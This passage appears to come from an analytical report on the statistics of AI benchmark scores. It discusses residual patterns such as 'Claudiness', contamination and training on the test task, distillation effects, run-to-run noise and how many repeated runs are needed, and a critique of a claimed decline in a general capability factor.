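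The ECI has a similar constraint. For its subject-specific values, Epoch AI chooses the capability that minimises the squared residuals, which makes a weighted sum of them almost exactly zero:

Σ_b α_b p_b (1 − p_b) × residual_b ≈ 0

Here α is a benchmark's slope and p is the predicted score. Benchmarks on the steep part of their curve have the most weight, so an exceptionally high score on one of them lowers the model's residuals on other benchmarks.

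A model's departures from the general factor are hardest to interpret when there are only two benchmarks, because a departure towards one is then a departure away from the other. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from 10 developers on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and GPQA Diamond, a test of science. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.72. Amin uses each model's departure from this trend to infer what its developer emphasised. But a model that scores higher on SWE-bench than the trend predicts could be unusually good at software engineering or unusually weak at science, and two scores cannot show which.

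### Claudiness

The best-known pattern in the residuals is the weak second component that Epoch AI named "Claudiness". It contrasts agent benchmarks with tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Seven benchmarks account for 81% of its squared weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
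| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest, all from OpenAI, were GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o mini, so the component doesn't simply reflect general capability.

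A model can score high on this component without being good at agent tasks. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the four agent benchmarks and average on the rest would score 1.47. A model that is average on the agent benchmarks but one standard deviation below average on the three other benchmarks in the table would score 0.89.

The component was only borderline in the parallel analysis, and Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores from similar models may have strengthened it. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so one model's strong result on a benchmark with few recorded scores could raise the filled-in scores of the others.

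Other analyses make chance a less likely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' curve predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

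The pattern continued in later models. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general level predicts. The mathematics shortfall may be shrinking, since the mathematics values of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general ECI. A surplus that recurs in models released after the original analysis is better evidence of a lasting difference than a borderline component in a single table.

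Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures these gaps by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating the model's capability from the benchmarks in one subject. The gaps are easier to interpret than raw residuals, but they are probably too small, because the general index includes the same subject's benchmarks and rises with them. If a third of a model's benchmarks test mathematics, and its capability there is 6 points above its capability elsewhere, its general value will be about 2 points above that lower level, and the reported gap will be only about 4 points.

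The scale may hide more of the difference. Epoch AI's documentation suggests that it also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their usual values within each subject. If so, these two models, which are among the most and least Claude-like, cannot show a gap between subjects. Some of the values also rest on very little data, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks per subject.

### Several causes of the same residual

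A model can score higher in programming than its general factor score predicts because of its developer's investment in programming, test questions in its training data, practice on similar questions, or distillation on another model's programs. Any of these causes can produce the same residual, so we can't tell from the residual alone which one is responsible. New tests can help because each cause should lead to different results on them.

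| Cause of the surplus | New questions like the old ones | A different benchmark of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation in the skill | Remains | Remains |
| Memorised test questions | Disappears | Disappears |
| Practice on the test's format or on close equivalents | Mostly remains | Shrinks or disappears, unless the two tests are very alike |
| Distillation | Remains if the teacher's outputs cover such questions | Remains only as far as the teacher's outputs cover it |

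A cause that affects all benchmarks equally produces no residual. If a developer's training data contained the answers to every public benchmark, the model would have a high general level and might have an unusually even profile. Small residuals therefore do not show that the training data was free of benchmark answers.

### New questions for an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the first of these tests to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The new problems needed about as many steps as the old ones and had answers of similar size.

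Scores would drop even without contamination if the new questions were harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets. People shown four old problems and one new one picked the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 problems when given old ones and 4.4 when given new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K came out also did about equally well on both sets.

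The worst models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new questions.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of only its largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. A strong model also has less to gain from memorising the answers, since one that would solve 95% of the questions anyway can gain at most 5 points.

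Memorisation explained only part of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation was only 0.36. A version of Mistral trained with feedback on each step of its solutions had a sharp drop even though it assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, but their scores hardly dropped. Developers may have overfitted to the benchmark indirectly, by collecting similar problems or by using GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

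Microsoft's Phi models show how hard it is to find a single cause. The model-written text in their training data could have included exercises much like those in GSM8K. Contamination, test preparation and distillation could all have contributed to the same surplus.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of question without using the test's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect of this preparation in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining data around then.

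For the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, because the older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little.

They also created the gap deliberately by giving some of the older models extra training. Those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it. When both groups then received the full extra training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

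Another experiment makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation for the MMLU gap. ARC Challenge, a science test, and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When the researchers instead listed the four answers and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, a gap about as large as the MMLU gap appeared. The questions were the same, so the newer models had mainly become better at the multiple-choice format.

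The newer models' skills could still be real even though the older models scored equally well after extra training. A model that can answer mathematics problems without further training is more useful than one that can't. But the older models needed so little training to catch up that the newer models' initial advantage is poor evidence that they would learn an unfamiliar task better.

When a leaderboard consists mostly of multiple-choice tests, practice on that format raises nearly all of a model's scores, so it raises the model's general factor score instead of producing a residual. A residual appears only when the analyst adds tests in another format, on which the model then seems to underperform.

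### Soft contamination

Training data can also contain questions that are worded differently from a test question but have the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few recent models whose data are public. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program picked out the texts most similar to each test question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

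They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the contest problems in CodeForces. No single filter that developers use to remove test questions caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates, because most filters look for matching strings of text. The data also contained exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected.

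A few false alarms could greatly inflate the share of problems with at least one duplicate, although Spiesberger and colleagues consider their duplicate counts lower bounds. The judge looked at up to 100 candidates per problem in each training dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 candidates would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems with no real duplicates. A second language model checked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many errors. The MBPP result is less vulnerable to false alarms because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

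To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark, pairing the story benchmark MuSR with a set of detective mysteries, ZebraLogic with school science questions, and MBPP with HumanEval. The table shows the score changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training material | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
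|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

A new set of MuSR questions would not have exposed the contamination, because Olmo 3 improved as much on questions it had not trained on as on those it had. An analyst would probably have concluded that the model specialised in reasoning about stories. Results on the related benchmark suggest otherwise, but that test might be too difficult to show a real improvement, since the model scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing.

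Results differed across the three benchmarks. Training on paraphrased puzzles barely improved ZebraLogic scores, though the model had already trained on about half of the test. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises improved HumanEval scores even more than MBPP scores, so the model apparently learned some programming that it could use elsewhere. Soft contamination and ordinary learning are hard to tell apart because they differ mainly in how far the gains extend.

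Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given question, and added duplicates of MuSR questions at this rate to a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without duplicates. About half of Olmo 3's advantage came from the copy without duplicates getting worse during training.

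The rate is realistic for one MBPP question but perhaps not for this experiment, because the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once and duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. They also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The result shows that a moderate amount of such material can raise a score by as much as a typical residual, but it doesn't show that this has happened for any particular model on MuSR.

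Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models, so Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for signs of contamination in the answers alone. They had a model rewrite 100 multiple-choice questions, deleting some information and adding irrelevant details, then answer from one or more of the damaged versions. Several models sometimes scored higher this way than from a single faithful version. Song and colleagues think that the fragments helped the models recall the test. But several rewritings also give a model more chances to work on the problem, which could raise its score without contamination.

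### Benchmarks that developers don't report

If companies prepare their models for the benchmarks they advertise, the models should seem more capable on those than on benchmarks no company mentions. Ho and colleagues tested this with 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later. Nine had appeared in the publications of at least one of eight large developers, and the other ten had not.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks than on the others, which is about two and a half months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22. But the test would miss many forms of preparation. A benchmark counts as reported for every model even if only one company mentioned it, and a company can prepare for a benchmark without publishing the result.

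The same classification helps to explain Claudiness. Of the four agent benchmarks with large positive weights, only OSWorld is among the reported ones. Anthropic had less reason to prepare its models specifically for the other three, The Agent Company, OSUniverse and the Factorio environment. Claude models' high scores on these tests are therefore more likely to reflect specialisation in agent tasks than preparation for particular benchmarks. Anthropic may still have trained its models on similar tasks, but a developer would also do that to build general skill at such work.

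### How distillation changes a profile

Distillation should help a model most on tasks that resemble the teacher's outputs. A small model trained to imitate solutions to mathematics problems learns from many steps of reasoning but few facts about history. Zhou and colleagues found weaker knowledge in distilled models, which fits this expectation, but those models were also smaller than their teacher, and smaller models generally know less.

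The experiment by Huan and colleagues gives a fairer comparison because it trained two copies of the same base model, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. A rough measure of each copy's general level is the average of its results in mathematics, other reasoning tasks (excluding planning), and non-reasoning tasks.

| Change in percentage points | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
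|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | +22 | +26 |
| General level | −1 | +14 |
| Mathematics residual | +23 | +12 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning produced similar gains in mathematics but very different profiles. Imitation left the general level almost unchanged, so the whole gain appears in the residual. Reinforcement learning raised the general level, and less than half of the gain appears in the residual. It also raised the score for other reasoning by almost 10 points, but the residual there fell by about 5 because the general level rose faster.

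The experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues were also a form of distillation. Olmo 3 was trained to imitate reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for the questions, and better teachers produced larger gains. Some of the 20-point rise on MuSR may therefore come from learning how Claude approaches such stories rather than from practising equivalent questions. Training Olmo 3 on the same duplicates with and without Claude's reasoning would separate the two effects. The MBPP result also shows that distillation doesn't have to be narrow, since imitating Claude on one set of programming exercises improved the score on another.

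Outsiders can seldom check what a commercial model learned from a teacher model. Ho and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose distillation, and that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have also trained on undisclosed amounts of synthetic text. If the teacher's outputs cover only a few subjects, the student will have large residuals in those subjects, as a specialist would. If they cover every subject, the student's general level will rise and its residuals may look normal.

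## How much item-level unevenness is chance?

Some residuals disappear when someone repeats the test, because language models pick their words partly at random and can solve an item on one attempt but fail it on the next. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, includes two runs of one model on the same 401 tasks. The runs differed only by a fix to a checking program. The result changed on 94 tasks (23%), 52 in one direction and 42 in the other, so the overall score moved by only 2.5 percentage points. If the runs had come from two different models, an analyst could easily have concluded that the models were equally capable but had different strengths.

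### Three sources of variation

A model's score depends on which items the benchmark contains, on the model's luck with each item, and on settings such as the prompt and the software that runs the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the first two. He treats the n items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. Let x be the share of attempts at an item that the model would get right in the long run. If the model attempts each item K times, the variance of its score is

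Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the model's true success rate differs from item to item. E[x(1 − x)], the average of x(1 − x) over the items, measures how much results vary by chance between attempts at the same item. Extra attempts at each item reduce only the chance term, while extra items reduce both terms.

In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the luck term is 1/6. Luck therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance in a single run. Two attempts per item cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Unlimited attempts would still leave the third that comes from the choice of items.

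Repeating a test under the same settings doesn't reduce the effect of those settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effect of a scoring method, for example, shrinks only if researchers average over several methods, because all attempts scored with one method share its effect.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same small reasoning models on five computer clusters with different hardware. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition-mathematics problems, one model's score varied by up to 8 points between clusters. If each score averaged ten runs, their default for this test, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 4 points, so the hardware probably mattered. They also compared two evaluation programs. One model scored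 26.6% with both, and another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, but chance could easily produce that gap in three runs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, cite earlier estimates that random word choice shifts a score by 1 to 3 points between runs and that changing the evaluation software shifts it by more than 5.

Prompts can also change which items are hard for a model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, under 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. Estimates of how hard each item was for a given model had reliabilities between 0.04 and 0.65 when based on a single combination.

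The pattern is steadier under one fixed prompt. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* drew 50 answers per item from the model Qwen3-8B and split them into random halves. Each item had its own mix of answers, which appeared in both halves. A weakness can therefore persist across repeated runs of one prompt and still disappear when someone rewords the question.

### Why a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers

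A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses among them, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. In principle, every run should then produce the same text.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes after that point may differ.

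*Beyond BLEU* (2026) uses a language model to write and answer questions about sign-language translations. Without random choice of tokens, two runs gave identical text for 99.96% of the answers but for only about 98% of the requests to invent wrong options. Longer outputs differed more often, so reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering, should be more affected.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a sequence of random choices, is an unreliable alternative. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most of the providers it tested don't let users set a seed, and those that do can't guarantee the same output after changes to their servers.

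Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so a success rate of 51% becomes 100% and one of 49% becomes 0%. This removes luck, but Var(x), the variance between questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A slight tendency toward the right or wrong answer then looks like a solid strength or weakness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variation in comparisons between models came from differences between items, and at 0.8 most came from luck, while the total stayed about the same.

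### Two identical models that disagree on 42% of items

Suppose two identical models each have a 0.7 probability of solving each item. In a single run, the first succeeds where the second fails on 21% of items on average (0.7 × 0.3), and the reverse happens on another 21%. They therefore disagree on about 42% of items by chance alone.

Real items differ in difficulty, so chance causes less disagreement between models than it would if all items were equally hard. Wang finds that success rates on many benchmarks follow a distribution with peaks near 0 and 1. Under that distribution, two identical models with an average score of p disagree on p(1 − p) of the items, which is 21% for an average of 0.7.

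On some tests the figure is lower still. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, lasting differences between problems accounted for 0.744 of the variance in single pass-or-fail results. If such a model scored 70% on average, it would disagree with an identical copy on 2 × (1 − 0.744) × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 11%, of problems. But most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and chance would probably matter more at higher temperatures.

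Three other studies had models repeat very different tasks. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of 14 models on 294 questions. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew sets of five answers to GPQA Diamond questions from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer 200 questions four times with the help of a geochemistry simulator.

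| Study | Repetitions | Result that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* | 2 | Right or wrong | 5% |
| *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* | 5 | Letter chosen | 12% |
| Zhou, Wen and colleagues | 5 | Pass or fail | 20% |
| *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* | 2 | Pass or fail | 23% |
| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* | 4 | Right or wrong | 59% |

The shares are not directly comparable, because more repetitions give an item's result more chances to change. A model that solves an item 95% of the time has a 19% chance of failing it at least once in four attempts. Even so, GPT-5.1's results with the simulator were clearly unstable. It got 42 of the 200 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right only some of the time.

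### How many runs a single item needs

Suppose one model solves an item 90% of the time and another solves it 60% of the time. After K runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / K) = √(0.33 / K)

The expected difference of 0.3 reaches the usual 5% significance level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so K must be at least 3.84 × 0.33/0.09, or about 15 runs of each model. With 15 runs, an analyst would still detect the difference only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below 0.3 as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 29 runs.

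Five runs per task are far too few to tell a real difference between models from chance. If two models each solve a task half the time, their scores over five runs will differ by 40 percentage points or more in 34% of cases. The gaps of that size between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 14 software-engineering tasks, mentioned earlier, also come from five runs per task.

If an analyst compares two identical models on 1,000 items at the 5% significance level, about 50 items will show a significant difference by chance. The analyst can guard against this by dividing the significance level by 1,000, but each model then needs about 60 runs per item for a 50% chance of detecting a gap between success rates of 0.9 and 0.6. Testing one pair of models this way takes 120,000 answers.

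### Repeated runs of whole benchmarks

Luck partly cancels when researchers average over items, so benchmark scores are steadier than individual results. How much steadier depends largely on the number of items. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. But a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the upper figures probably describe the range between runs. In their main results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 7 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and usually below 2 points on the 500 problems of MATH500.

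Variation of that size can create or hide an apparent gain in mathematical skill. DeepScaleR, a small DeepSeek model given extra reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, against 28.7% for the original model. With one run of each, the standard deviation of the difference would be 8.2 points, almost as large as the gain. With ten runs of each, it falls to 2.6 points. Three other versions of the DeepSeek model, called Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024 and found no significant improvement.

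Newer models also vary between runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether models reject problems that contain a flaw. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 out of 30 in three runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28. When the researchers repeated two comparisons between Claude versions about a day later, only one of the original gaps held. Opus 5 did worse in the repeat than in any of its earlier runs, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or a change to the model Anthropic was serving.

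In *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of counting objects in images, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3, depending partly on the prompt. To be distinguishable, two single runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2 standard deviations, which is 0.5 points at the low end and 6.8 at the high end. Because each standard deviation comes from only three runs, *DecoyCount* uses a pooled threshold of 1.93 points for all its comparisons. Chance matters less on *GIM* (2026), which has 820 items. Five runs of each model gave nearly the same ranking as a single run would have.

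A ranking that is stable on one set of items may still change on another. When Zhou, Wen and colleagues accounted for the choice of problems, they could not tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. Most of the uncertainty came from that choice, so running the same problems an unlimited number of times would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

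Comparing two models problem by problem removes much of the uncertainty, because a set of unusually hard problems lowers both scores. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models' averages must differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

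### What share of the gaps survives repetition

One run per model is not enough to distinguish lasting differences between models on particular items from luck, because either can make one model succeed where the other fails. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks graded by a language model, and it also applies to tests with fixed answers.

Wang separates lasting item-by-item differences between models from luck by drawing many answers to the same item, about 1,000 per problem for each model on MATH500. On that benchmark, the standard error due to lasting differences between two models was typically less than half the standard error due to luck. Variance is the square of standard error, so lasting differences typically made up less than a fifth (0.25/1.25) of the variance in single-run comparisons. For two training runs that started from the same model, measured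 on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of standard errors was about one sixth, so lasting differences made up less than 3% of the variance.

These results are compatible with the 74% that Zhou, Wen and colleagues attribute to lasting differences between problems, because their figure describes one model at a time and includes difficulty that every model faces. Suppose two models each solve half the problems, and lasting differences between problems account for 74.4% of the variance in each model's results. If the models' true success rates correlate at 0.9 across problems, lasting differences account for only 22% of the variance in the per-problem gap between one run of each model. If the success rates correlate at 0.7, the share is 47%. Chance can therefore cause most of the disagreement between two similar models even when most of the variance in each model's own results is lasting.

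In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) studied a related error. Picking the best model for each problem after seeing the results also means picking the luckiest one. They trained the same vision-language model five times on 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers per model to each of 240 new problems. They counted a problem as covered if a model solved it at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best of the five models for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single model.

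They then shuffled the answers to each problem among the five models, which removes any real specialisation, but the apparent advantage still averaged 9.6 points. When they chose the models using half the answers and scored them on the other half, only 2.0 points were left, or 18% of the original gap, and even that could be noise. But their tests would detect a true advantage of about 5 points only half the time, so the results don't rule out modest specialisation.

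Models that differ only in their random seed have little reason to specialise, but Cakiroglu and colleagues found lasting differences when they trained versions more strongly on different datasets. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) covers nine models and 5,000 questions. Choosing a model that had answered correctly, whenever there was one, gave 82.7% accuracy, while the best automatic method for choosing a model reached 68.4%. The ideal choice was about as accurate when the researchers collected ten answers per model and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were. Much of the potential gain therefore remains after repeated sampling, although a majority vote, like a temperature of zero, exaggerates small tendencies by turning a 60% success rate into certain success.

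*VidRouteBench* (2026) gives a more exact share for systems that generate video from text. Picking the best system for each prompt gave an advantage of 0.426 on the benchmark's scale when the same outputs were used for both picking and scoring. On new outputs from the same systems, the advantage was 0.199, or 47% as large. The options included cheaper and more expensive settings, and some prompts tolerate a cheap setting better than others. The same analysis of 12 closed models on RewardBench, a test of judging answers, found almost no specialisation predictable from the prompt.

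The share of item-level differences that isn't chance depends mainly on how different the models are. A disagreement between two versions of one model is mostly chance unless repeated runs show otherwise, but a substantial part of the differences between models from different developers can be real. These studies measure the gap in different ways, so none of them gives a percentage for language models in general.

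### How noise hides part of the general factor

Independent noise makes models look more uneven and, as in the earlier comparison with human tests, weakens the correlations between benchmarks. When two benchmarks have different reliabilities, ρ₁ and ρ₂, the correction becomes

r_true = r_observed / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.73 between them becomes 0.73/0.9, or 0.81, after correcting for unreliability. For five equally correlated benchmarks, this correction would raise the first principal component's share of the variance from 78% to 85%. The earlier correction to Ilić and Gignac's average of 0.73 was much smaller because their long tests were more reliable.

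Shorter benchmarks need a larger correction for chance. Suppose scores on a 30-item test have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 5. The reliability of a single run is then 1 − 25/225, or 0.89. Among leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of only 7 points, the same amount of luck lowers the reliability to 1 − 25/49, or 0.49. Two such tests with a true correlation of 0.81 would have an observed correlation of 0.40. Analysts who compare only the best models may therefore mistake what is mostly noise for separate skills.

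Averaging explains how noisy items can produce a strong general factor. Suppose every pair of items, within and between two benchmarks of 100 items each, correlates at only 0.1 across models. One item then says almost nothing about another. But the benchmark totals correlate at

(100 × 100 × 0.1) / (100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1) = 0.92

because the shared part adds up while the independent parts largely cancel.

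Hardy and colleagues also conclude that ordinary benchmark scores understate how strongly benchmarks are related. However, correcting the correlations by dividing by the reliability works only if the errors are independent. A fault in the evaluation software that affects one model on every test raises the correlations, and the leftover dependence that Hardy and colleagues found between items can raise them too. The correction would then inflate a figure that is already too high. Repeated runs also do not reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it every time.

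## Are model families becoming more alike or more different?

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what we compare, because two models can get the same questions wrong and still have different strengths. Model rankings on different benchmarks may agree less than they used to, developers may be producing models with more distinct strengths and weaknesses, and models may fail on more of the same items. Any of these can change without the others. For example, if every new model were equally bad at planning, models would share more errors, but their rankings would stay the same.

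### The rise and fall of the general factor

The main evidence that rankings agree less comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute published in April 2026. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from seven organisations, dating from February 2019 (GPT-2) to December 2025. More than half of the table is empty, mostly because early models lack scores on new benchmarks and recent models lack scores on old ones. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and calculated principal components for each period from four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH (a set of competition problems).

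| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | First component's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest in the second period because all developers followed the same recipe of training larger networks on more text. Developers then tried different network designs, tuned models for code, gave them tools and trained them to reason at length. He believes this made their models specialise.

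### Testing the decline

The 64% comes from only four models. With so few, a correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. If the scores were random, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore compatible with either a general factor as strong as before or no general factor. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that four models are too few for a parallel analysis.

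He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period, which he takes as a hint of a second factor. That value can't be right, because the eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks add up to 4 and the first component, with 64% of the variance, accounts for 2.56. The reported eigenvalues seem to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, since dividing by that factor gives the appendix's values for the two middle periods. The last period has four models, so the corrected second eigenvalue is 1.41. Four models can produce at most three components with any variance, and these have an average eigenvalue of 1.33, so 1.41 is unremarkable.

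Saturation adds to the problem. Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%. When all the models in a period score close to the ceiling, luck and test settings can decide their order, and correlations with other benchmarks fall even if the models have not specialised.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. The second component's share grew only from 3.1% to 3.9%. He argues that the older, much weaker models in this growing sample hide the recent decline. They probably do, since a wider range of ability raises every correlation. But the same effect could have produced the high share in his second period.

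That matters for the better-supported part of the decline, from the second period to the third. On five benchmarks (the same four plus GPQA Diamond), the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain this because each period covers only a few months, but the second period lasted 13 months and the third six. In his data, MATH scores rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year. At that rate, the trend alone would give MATH scores a standard deviation of about 11 points over 13 months and 5 over six months, so progress probably inflated the second period's share more than the third's.

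A narrower range of models could also explain the drop. Shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. The average correlation would fall that much if the later models' general levels were about half as spread out and nothing else changed. Parallel analysis supported only one component in both periods.

Krakauer also found signs of a strong general factor when he tried to remove the time trend from the whole sample. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line between release date and score, then subtracted it from the scores. The trend explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, with GSM8K the lowest and GPQA Diamond the highest. After he removed it, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, and the first component's share of the variation had fallen only from 90% to 77%.

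Krakauer gives two further signs of change. One is the effective number of dimensions, which he calculates from the eigenvalues λ:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

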